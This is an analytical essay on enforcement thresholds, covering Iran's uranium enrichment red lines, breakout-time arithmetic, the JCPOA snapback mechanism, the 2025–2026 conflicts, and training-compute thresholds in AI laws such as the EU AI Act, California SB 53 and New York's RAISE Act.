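But other people had to convert the drawing into kilograms to find out what he had forbidden. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for the UN, assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. An efficient plant, leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, could make that from 127 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran kept its uranium as uranium hexafluoride, and 127 kilograms of uranium make about 190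 kilograms of that compound. A plant run for speed would leave perhaps 5 percent in its waste and need around 230 kilograms of the compound. Analysts and officials settled on 240 to 250 kilograms, which leaves a little for losses. Someone who assumed slower, more efficient enrichment could have drawn the line fifty kilograms lower.

IAEA reports from the period show how Iran behaved as it approached the figure.

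| IAEA report | Produced so far at 20 percent (kg of hexafluoride) | Still held as hexafluoride (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

Iran produced far more than 250 kilograms but never held that much in the form centrifuges can use. It sent the rest to be made into uranium oxide, a powder used in fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Over the same fifteen months, it raised its number of installed centrifuges from about 11,500 to about 19,000.

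Those machines mattered because Netanyahu cared about how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. That depends on both the stockpile and centrifuge capacity, and his line covered only the stockpile. If Iran had 250 kilograms at 20 percent and each centrifuge did 0.8 units of separative work a year, finishing a bomb's worth would take about 20 days with 11,500 machines running and 12 days with 19,000. Many of the new machines were not yet running, but Iran could install them without approaching the line, which made the line incomplete in Altman's terms. Guzansky reckoned that Iran could also make the uranium it had converted to oxide usable for weapons again within a few weeks.

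Netanyahu thought the line had worked, and said in 2013 that Iran had not crossed it. Without conversion, Iran's stock of 20 percent material would have passed 250 kilograms by February of that year, so Iran did hold back from something it could easily have done. The line doesn't fully explain this restraint. Iran had already sent about half the material for conversion by August 2012, before the speech, and the Tehran reactor did need fuel. But Iran had much more oxide than the reactor could soon use, which suggests that it converted the material at least partly to stay under 250 kilograms.

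Iran most likely both respected the line and worked around it. It accepted a limit on one quantity and expanded what the limit did not cover. Guzansky warns that precise limits invite this, and prefers somewhat vague lines. Even so, the line seems to have gained about a year, more than Israel's earlier lines had. That year was useful because in November 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching to 20 percent in return for some relief from sanctions.

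### Breakout time as a line

A limit on the stock ignores the machines, and a limit on the machines ignores the stock. Breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, takes account of both:

T = S/C + d

S is the separative work still to do, C is the work the plant can do in a year, and d is the delay while engineers rearrange the cascades. The next table omits d and sets C at 5,000 units a year, which is modest by the standards of Iran's programme.

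| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb (kg) | Work still to do (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 | 5,400 | 13 months |
| 3.67 percent | 740 | 1,900 | 20 weeks |
| 20 percent | 128 | 500 | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 | 125 | 9 days |

The estimate depends on how well each machine works, how many would run, and how much uranium a bomb needs, and outsiders are unsure of all three. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) puts the last figure at around 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 28. If either figure could be right, and the plant's capacity could be larger or smaller than it seems by a factor of 1.5, the five-week estimate becomes a range from two weeks to nearly eight.

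An error of that size does little harm when the estimate is a year, the American aim in the 2015 agreement. If the true figure is half that, the enforcer still has six months to notice and respond. When the estimate is a week or two, the same error determines whether Iran could finish between two inspections.

American officials nevertheless used breakout time as their main gauge of danger, and it came to work as a loose red line. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put it at "one or two weeks", down from about a year in 2018. Washington had not promised to act at any point in between, and with a shrinking estimate, an enforcer has no particular day on which to act. Iran had no good way of knowing where the limit was either, because the estimate was an American calculation and partly secret.

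Breakout time also leaves out the work of turning uranium into a weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that this would take Iran "several months". Officials who considered this work the real barrier could watch breakout time approach zero and still believe they had time left.

### The case for a line at 90 percent

In January 2021, after the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent. In April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent. Hardly any civilian reactor needs uranium enriched to that level.

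Later that year Brewer and Miller, unhappy with phrases like "too close for comfort", argued that Washington should threaten force if Iran enriched to 90 percent. That figure has much in its favor. People associate it with bombs, Iran could not easily explain it as civilian, and in 2021 inspectors were still visiting the plants and could have detected it. Iran could also still comply, because it had not yet enriched to that level. Apart from zero, 90 percent is probably the most salient stopping point on the scale for two suspicious parties.

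A line at 90 percent enrichment was weak because Iran was already at 60 percent, with only about 2 percent of the enrichment work left to do. Noronha adds that uranium at 60 percent might be usable in a crude bomb without further enrichment.

In January 2023, IAEA inspectors took samples from equipment at Fordow that contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation while it was adjusting its cascades. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had collected any uranium enriched above 60 percent, and a few months later it said its evidence was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. If the particles had measured 91 percent, an enforcer with a red line at 90 would have had to decide whether microscopic particles were a reason for war. A workable line would also need to specify a minimum amount, but the target could then practise making amounts below that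 minimum.

No president publicly adopted the 90 percent line, though Washington reportedly gave Iran similar warnings in private. Iran behaved as if the line existed. So far as anyone knows, it never enriched uranium to 90 percent, and instead built up its stock at 60 percent. Noronha describes Iran as having plenty of room to escalate "horizontally", by accumulating material, but little room to escalate "vertically", by raising the enrichment level. The stock at 60 percent was 142.1 kilograms in May 2024. The IAEA estimated that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

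Brewer and Miller were probably right that Iran would treat 90 percent enrichment as a serious limit. But Iran could get so close to 90 percent without reaching it that the limit did not protect Israel and the United States from what they feared. Israel and the United States attacked while Iran was still below 90 percent, so staying under the limit did not protect Iran either.

### What the attackers said in 2025 and 2026

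President Trump reopened talks with Iran in the spring of 2025. On 14 April his envoy, Steve Witkoff, told Fox News that Iran did not need to enrich past 3.67 percent, which sounded like an offer to let it enrich up to that level. A day later Witkoff said Iran must "stop and eliminate" enrichment. In May he told ABC that enrichment was the "one very, very clear red line" and that the United States could not allow "even 1 percent" of an enrichment capability.

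The demand for zero enrichment returned the American line to where it had been in 2006. It was much clearer than "too close for comfort". But zero had been close to the status quo in 2006, and by 2025 it required Iran to give up nineteen years of work. Iran refused. The demand was compellence, and Trump had given Iran about two months to reach a deal.

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn it into weapons, and might have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Israel's military said Iran was nearing the "point of no return", the phrase that Shaul Mofaz, then defence minister, had used in 2003. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the two allies disagreed about the main justification for the attack. Trump said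 that it was day 61 of his 60-day ultimatum. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, with the stated aim of destroying Iran's capacity to enrich.

The American part of this comes closer to enforcement of the zero line than anything else in the table, but the line does not explain why the attack came when it did. Iran had been enriching for nineteen years and had held uranium enriched to 60 percent for four. A better explanation is that attacking had become less risky. In August 2024 Noronha had written that Iran relied on Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, to threaten Israel with a punishing war, and would struggle to deter a strike if Israel crippled Hezbollah. That autumn Israel did cripple it, and also destroyed much of Iran's air defence. In the erosion model, the burden of enforcement had dropped sharply while the harm still to come had grown.

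The second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, had even less to do with a numerical threshold. The June 2025 bombing had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, and inspectors had not been back to any of the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran could have announced that it had passed a given level. Within hours of the new attack, Trump set out what CBS News' *Trump's goals for the Iran war and what he's saying now* calls an aggressive list of war aims, covering Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and a change of regime. When an enforcer has that many aims, the target can't tell which concession, if any, would have prevented the attack.

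Iran answered by attacking ships and closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's oil. When Iran threatened to close the strait in 2012, the Obama administration secretly warned its supreme leader that disrupting shipping would cross a red line, and Guzansky thinks the warning worked. By 2026 Iran was already suffering the sort of punishment it had been warned of, so it had much less to lose by closing the strait.

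### The memorandum of June 2026

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated talks on a memorandum to end the war. The two sides gave contradictory accounts of the terms. A White House official said that Iran had agreed to dismantle its nuclear programme and destroy its enriched uranium (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says deal with US closer than ever as Trump lashes out*). Netanyahu's office said Trump had promised that the material would be removed. Iran's official news agency replied that removal was not under discussion and that Iran would insist on its right to enrich (AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*). Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) reported a draft that would have stopped enrichment for 15 to 20 years.

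The text that Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June was much softer. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms:

- Iran repeated its promise never to "procure or develop nuclear weapons".
- The two sides would settle what to do with the enriched stock, and at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.
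- They left enrichment itself to a final deal, to be reached within 60 days unless both agreed to extend.
- The United States undertook to end all its sanctions on Iran.

So after two wars over enrichment, the only agreed text contained no limit on it.

The agreement broke down over shipping before the negotiators could settle the nuclear terms. Iran had promised its "best efforts" for safe passage through the strait, and took this to mean ships should follow routes it approved. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels and retaliated. The negotiators met again in Doha, but by mid-July the two countries were back in open conflict, each accusing the other of violating the agreement first (Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026)). The memorandum expired on 17 August with no extension (MercoPress'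 *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026)). Joey Hood, a former State Department official for Iran, thought it was "doomed to fail" because its wording was so loose (Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026)).

Full-scale fighting had paused by then, and indirect talks continued. In September Trump rejected an Iranian offer to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within a week if the United States lifted its naval blockade and its sanctions on oil sales. Washington wanted nuclear concessions, while Iran wanted to talk about the strait and the blockade (Ravid, *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*, 2026). In late October ANI (2026) reported a draft under which Iran would send its highly enriched uranium to a third country or reduce it. Within about ten days Iran had ruled out sending it abroad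 (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). By 13 November Trump was calling a deal to end the war unnecessary, according to CBS News (*U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*).

### A stock that nobody can measure

All of these proposals concern a quantity that nobody outside Iran can now measure. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the bombing, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The agency said in a report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, or confirm that Iran had stopped enriching. The familiar figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for the day the first war began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

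IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The tunnels may also contain an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing started that day. In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, inspectors still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any nuclear material. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA called the lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern" (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

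Washington has no measurement of Iran's stockpile, whereas in the dispute over 150-kiloton tests it had measurements with a known error and had to decide how far to trust them. If it announced that Iran may keep no more than 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, it could not tell whether Iran was over the limit, so it could neither punish a violation nor reward compliance. Iran would then have little reason to take the limit seriously.

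A demand that Iran give up everything runs into the same trouble. Suppose Iran handed over 400 kilograms and said the bombing had destroyed the rest. That might be true, but the missing 41 kilograms, about 9 percent of the total, would be almost the 42 that a plant needs to make one bomb. Inspectors would have to account for nearly the whole stock, including whatever lies under rubble, before anyone could tell whether Iran had complied. Claims of success face the same problem. When Trump spoke in August of "the essential denuclearization of Iran", PBS News' *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (2026) objected that Iran probably still had material and machinery for making weapons.

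The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich, probably by much more than any of the earlier lines had, but they also ended the inspections from which Israel and the United States learned how much uranium Iran had. The attackers have gained years if the stock is buried in the tunnels and Iran cannot reach it, but they may have lost the warning they used to have if Iran moved a tenth of it to a small plant that nobody has found.

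On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran at the IAEA's board of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors back in (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Access is now a more promising demand than any figure in kilograms, because the whole board can see whether Iran has granted it. But Iran has just been bombed twice, and may expect inspectors' findings to help its enemies choose targets for a third attack.

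## The 2015 Iran agreement and its graduated and automatic penalties

From January 2016 to July 2019, Iran kept its nuclear programme almost exactly within the numerical limits of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which it had concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Until then, Israel and the United States had drawn one line at a time and left the punishment vague. The agreement set dozens of small limits, gave inspectors the access to measure them, and laid out a procedure for restoring sanctions if Iran broke the limits.

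### Many small limits and a year of warning

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the agreement and reproduces it in full. These were the main limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044, with no uranium in them | 15 years |
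| Heavy water | About 130 tonnes | 15 years |

Iran had to make large cuts to reach these numbers. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Council that Iran would lose two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 percent of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

None of the numbers marks a natural stopping place. The negotiators chose the uranium limits to work together so that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, would always be about a year. The US Treasury expected the limits to lengthen breakout time fivefold.

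A rough check of the arithmetic gives thirteen months for Iran to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The permitted 300 kilograms of hexafluoride contain 203 kilograms of uranium, about 27 percent of the 740 kilograms that one bomb requires when the uranium is enriched to 3.67 percent. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. The whole process takes about 4,400 units of separative work, and 5,060 centrifuges, at 0.8 units each a year, provide about 4,050 units a year.

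A small breach of one limit changes this result only slightly. With 330 kilograms instead of 300, Iran would save eight or nine days, and with 440 extra centrifuges it would save about a month. The other parties could work out how much a given breach mattered, which is hard to do when a single line represents all of the enforcer's fears.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought that asking for a whole year sent the wrong signal. The United States needed less than a year to move forces into place against known sites, and new sanctions would take much longer than a year to work, so the long window suggested to him that Washington was unsure it would act. He may be right, but a long window also leaves time for arguments among allies.

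### The heavy water of 2016

Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water, lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The agreement covered it because such reactors can produce plutonium for bombs.

Iran's stock of heavy water went over 130 tonnes twice in the first year, according to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*. On 17 February 2016 it reached 130.9 tonnes, and a week later Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad. On 8 November it stood at 130.1 tonnes. The head of the IAEA had raised the matter with Iran six days earlier, and on 9 November Iran told the agency that it would export another 5 tonnes. Later that month, the press reported that 11 tonnes were going to Oman.

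Nobody punished Iran for either excess. The United States had bought 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water that year, for $8.6 million, to help Iran stay under the limit. An American spokesman pointed out that Iran had made no effort to hide what it was doing. The agreement also only "estimated" Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export, so a lawyer could argue that holding 130.9 tonnes did not violate it.

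In 2017 the Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the agreement had no agreed penalty short of restoring all UN sanctions. It compared this to a legal code with the death penalty for every crime, under which nearly all crimes go unpunished.

The second excess gives some support to the idea that the limit was eroding, since Iran had not learned from the first to stay safely below it. But erosion should make each excess larger than the last, and the second was smaller. Neither brought Iran closer to a bomb, because Iran had already filled the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor with concrete. The episode suggests that quiet complaint is enough for breaches the target has little reason to commit, but it is poor evidence about breaches the target wants.

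### How snapback worked

For serious breaches the agreement had a procedure that soon became known as snapback:

1. A government that believes another party is breaking the agreement complains to the Joint Commission, where all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days and the foreign ministers can take another 15. If an advisory board has given an opinion, the commission has 5 more days to consider it. The parties can extend the two 15-day periods by consensus.
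2. If the complaint is still unresolved, the government may notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after 10 days, the Council's president has to.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise. The complaining government can prevent this by reporting that the problem has been solved.

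The full sequence takes about 65 days. That is well within a breakout time of one year, but it would have used up most of the ten or eleven weeks that the Treasury's figure implies for breakout before the deal.

Russia or China can normally veto new Security Council sanctions, as both did for North Korea in 2022. Under snapback, the Council instead votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto by the United States, Britain or France brings the sanctions back.

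This meant Iran could not count on its friends to block the punishment, but it could still doubt that anyone would start the process. Iran had stated in the text that if the others restored sanctions "in whole or in part", it would treat this as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A government that used snapback over a few kilograms therefore risked losing every limit in the deal at once. Senate testimony from the Washington Institute in August 2015 called this a built-in disincentive and predicted that Iran would take only small steps over the line. FDD (2015), a think tank that opposed the deal, added that European companies with new investments in Iran would press their governments not to act.

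Levine, who defended the agreement, replied that its opponents wrongly assumed snapback was the only way to enforce it. He was right about the text, which also allowed a complaining party to stop performing its commitments "in part", for example by restoring a few of its national sanctions. But Iran's counter-threat also applied to partial penalties, and the parties had not agreed which partial penalty would follow which breach.

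### The American withdrawal and Iran's timed breaches

The United States, one of the agreement's enforcers, was the first party to abandon it. In May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits, President Trump withdrew and began restoring American sanctions. Iran was punished even though it had complied, which is the failure of assurance that Pauly warns about. Snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran, so the only remedy the text offered Iran was to stop complying.

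Iran reduced its compliance in stages. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would no longer observe some of the limits, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver the trade and banking it had been promised. When they did not, it took another step, and then another roughly every 60 days.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg, then enriched to 4.5 percent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on developing advanced centrifuges |
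| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges |

Iran said it would reverse all of this if the sanctions relief came back. It had in effect built the kind of graduated response that Schelling recommended, with deadlines and small, reversible penalties. The response failed as pressure on the Europeans, mainly because they could not make their companies defy American sanctions.

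Iran's announced steps were much more effective at wearing down the agreement's limits. *Letter dated 28 August 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) describes how Germany, France and Britain responded. The three governments first used the complaints procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran's last announced step. The parties then agreed they needed more time. Negotiations in 2021 and 2022 might have brought both Iran and the United States back into compliance, but by the European account Iran twice rejected the proposed terms. The three governments notified the Security Council more than five and a half years after their complaint.

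By May 2025 Iran's stock was "more than 40 times the JCPoA limit", according to a UK government paper. That multiple is right only if the 8,400 kilograms is compared with the 203 kilograms of uranium in the permitted 300 kilograms of hexafluoride. Dividing by 300 gives 28. Each round of talks had given the Europeans a new reason to hope that Iran would stop, and in the erosion model such hope keeps the enforcer waiting. Their hope was not foolish in 2021 but became harder to justify after August 2022.

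### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first to try to use snapback. On 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the agreement, it notified the Security Council of Iran's breaches. Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant, and it argued that this entitled it to use snapback. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected that a country could not leave an agreement and still use its penalties, and the Council's president declined to act on the notification. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them. Iran's Mission to the UN has since claimed that the Council "confirmed" the United States had no standing, though the Council never voted on that. The penalty was meant to be automatic, but in practice it depended on other governments agreeing that it had been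 validly triggered.

The Europeans believed they had standing to trigger snapback, but the mechanism was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. After that date, new UN sanctions would have needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Because snapback took 30 days, the Europeans had to begin by the middle of September. Britain, France and Germany began the process by notifying the Council on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

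They also offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors resume their work, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France still found Iran's response inadequate because Iran had not disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of its uranium.

On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* (2025). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. Holding the vote on continuing relief rather than on imposing sanctions still mattered, because Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions.

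Russia and China then put forward a proposal for a six-month extension, to 18 April 2026, which they had first circulated in August (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). The proposal failed on 26 September by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

### Who accepts that the sanctions returned

Iran rejected the result at once. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called snapback "legally void, politically reckless and procedurally flawed" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). On 18 October Iran declared the agreement's limits over. China, Iran and Russia argued in a joint letter that the Europeans had themselves broken the agreement and skipped steps in its complaints procedure, and so could not use its penalties (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, 2025).

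Both sides can cite the text. Resolution 2231 requires a participant only to give notice of an issue it "believes" to be significant non-performance, and Britain argues that nothing more is necessary. But under the agreement, the complaining government should also describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the complaints procedure. Russia maintains that this procedure never properly began in 2020. The Europeans answer that the official who coordinated the Joint Commission publicly acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it. Russia also objects that the Europeans kept sanctions in place after October 2023, when the agreement required them to lift more.

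The European case seems stronger on the narrow question of whether the notification was valid. Iran's breaches were enormous and public, and the UN's own staff and the IAEA have treated the old resolutions as back in force. In practice, the matter is still unsettled. The 2015 negotiators found a way to restore sanctions despite a veto, but not to administer them afterwards. At a Council meeting on 10 March 2026, covered in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), the United States complained that Russia and China had blocked the sanctions committee's report and were delaying the choice of its chair. It also accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in breach of the restored sanctions.

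The return of sanctions did not make Iran comply either, and Iran kept inspectors away from its highly enriched uranium. By 2025 Iran had few limits left to abandon, so its counter-threat had also lost most of its force. This made snapback easier for the Europeans to use, but by then it could achieve much less than in 2019.

### Small penalties and their price

The standard account of graduated punishment comes from the regulation of business. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspension or loss of the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near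 the base, because firms know that the regulator can escalate. Like Schelling, they saw that a drastic penalty is hard to use when it is the only one available.

The Iran agreement had the base of such a pyramid (talks in the Joint Commission) and the top (snapback), but very little in between. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, had wanted a separate penalty for each marginal violation, and hoped that other countries would join the United States in imposing these penalties.

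Small penalties are easier to believe because they hurt the enforcer less, but a target may decide that they are worth accepting. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes this happening at day-care centres in Haifa. When the centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late, late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were buying extra time. Late pick-ups stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

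Suppose a step is worth g to the target, inspectors detect it with probability q, and the penalty is f. The penalty deters only if

qf > g

so if a step is worth 4 and inspectors catch half of such steps, the penalty has to be more than 8. It also has to hurt the enforcer less than letting the step pass would, or the enforcer won't impose it. For some steps no penalty meets both conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to raise the penalty for each repeat, so that the target can't go on buying steps at the same price. That works for a regulator who stands above a firm. A state can answer each penalty with a breach of its own, as Iran did in 2019, and then both sides climb.

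### What a finer ladder would have needed

The penalty for exceeding a limit on a continuous quantity can rise continuously with the excess. Suppose a foreign bank had collected Iran's oil revenue and held back 1 percent of each month's total for every 10 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride above 300. Iran would have lost 3 percent at 330 kilograms and 30 percent at 600. Nobody would have had to decide whether to start a crisis over 301 kilograms, and a measurement error of 2 kilograms would have changed the penalty by 0.2 percent of the month's revenue.

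Iran would have had to accept such deductions in advance and give up its right to leave the deal over any partial penalty. In exchange, it would have needed the money to be reliably released as soon as the stock fell. Snapback allowed a similar reversal only during the 30 days before UN sanctions returned. After that, lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

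The graduated penalties would also have had to stay in force for as long as the danger lasted. A fixed expiry date gave Iran a reason to wait and the Europeans a reason to use their largest penalty before they lost it, whatever the state of the talks. The parties could have tied the expiry date to Iran's conduct, so that each year of breaches added a year to the agreement.

None of this would have dealt with the American withdrawal in 2018. Graduated penalties that also bound the enforcers might have let Iran run an agreed number of extra centrifuges for each month that someone withheld the promised sanctions relief. Iran's 60-day steps were an improvised version of this, in amounts that nobody else had accepted. Even an agreed version would probably not have kept Trump in the deal, since he objected to the limits and to their expiry. But it might have kept Iran's response small enough to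 reverse when a new American president returned to talks in 2021.

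## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Like the negotiators with Iran, lawmakers regulating the most advanced AI models could not easily measure what worried them, so they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy. A 2023 US executive order and later laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union set it at 10^25. Companies may cross these thresholds, but those that do take on duties, such as reporting and risk assessment, and face punishment only for neglecting them.

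### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a piece of text averaging a little less than a word, and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. Each prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working out the adjustment takes about 4 more. For pretraining, the first stage of training, a common estimate of the compute is therefore

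C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European line and under the American ones.

Someone who knows the hardware can check this another way. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed in practice. The chips would finish training this model in about 65 days and reach 10^26 operations in six months. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

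Training-compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, when there is nothing to test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, found enough public data to estimate training compute confidently for only some well-known models.

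Models trained with more compute have also been more capable, at least among those of the same period and design. More pretraining lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

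### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | Status | What crossing triggers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | None in the order |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Duties began August 2025 | Notice to the European Commission; testing; assessing and reducing "systemic" risks; incident reports; security | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
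| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework that they must follow | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

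None of the four thresholds bans anything. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest, forbidding large developers to develop or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so any company can file one.

In both states a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the clauses on fines apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that crosses 10^26 still has to publish a report on its model, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

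Nothing special happens to a model at 10^26 operations, and the tenfold gap between the European and American figures suggests how arbitrary both are. Yet the American figure remained in use after the order that introduced it was revoked. California and New York copied the order's wording almost exactly, and under SB 53, reviewers should follow any federal definition that suits the law's purpose. This is a small example of Schelling's point that a limit can rest on shared expectations alone, since 10^26 was the obvious figure for the next government once one had used it.

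### The same ability for less compute

Iran and North Korea approached or crossed the red lines set for them. A compute threshold can stop marking the same level of ability even if no developer crosses it, because better methods and data let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a common rule of thumb, then an ability that took 10^25 operations takes 10^25/9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, two years later. A model with that ability would have met the European threshold initially but would be far below it two years later.

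A more recent estimate gives a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took an openly published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

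| Years later | Compute for the same ability, falling 1.9-fold a year | Falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

The true rate for the leading companies could well be higher than 1.9. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold, and only publicly known methods. They also looked only at pretraining.

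In November 2026, OpenAI, one of those companies, published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

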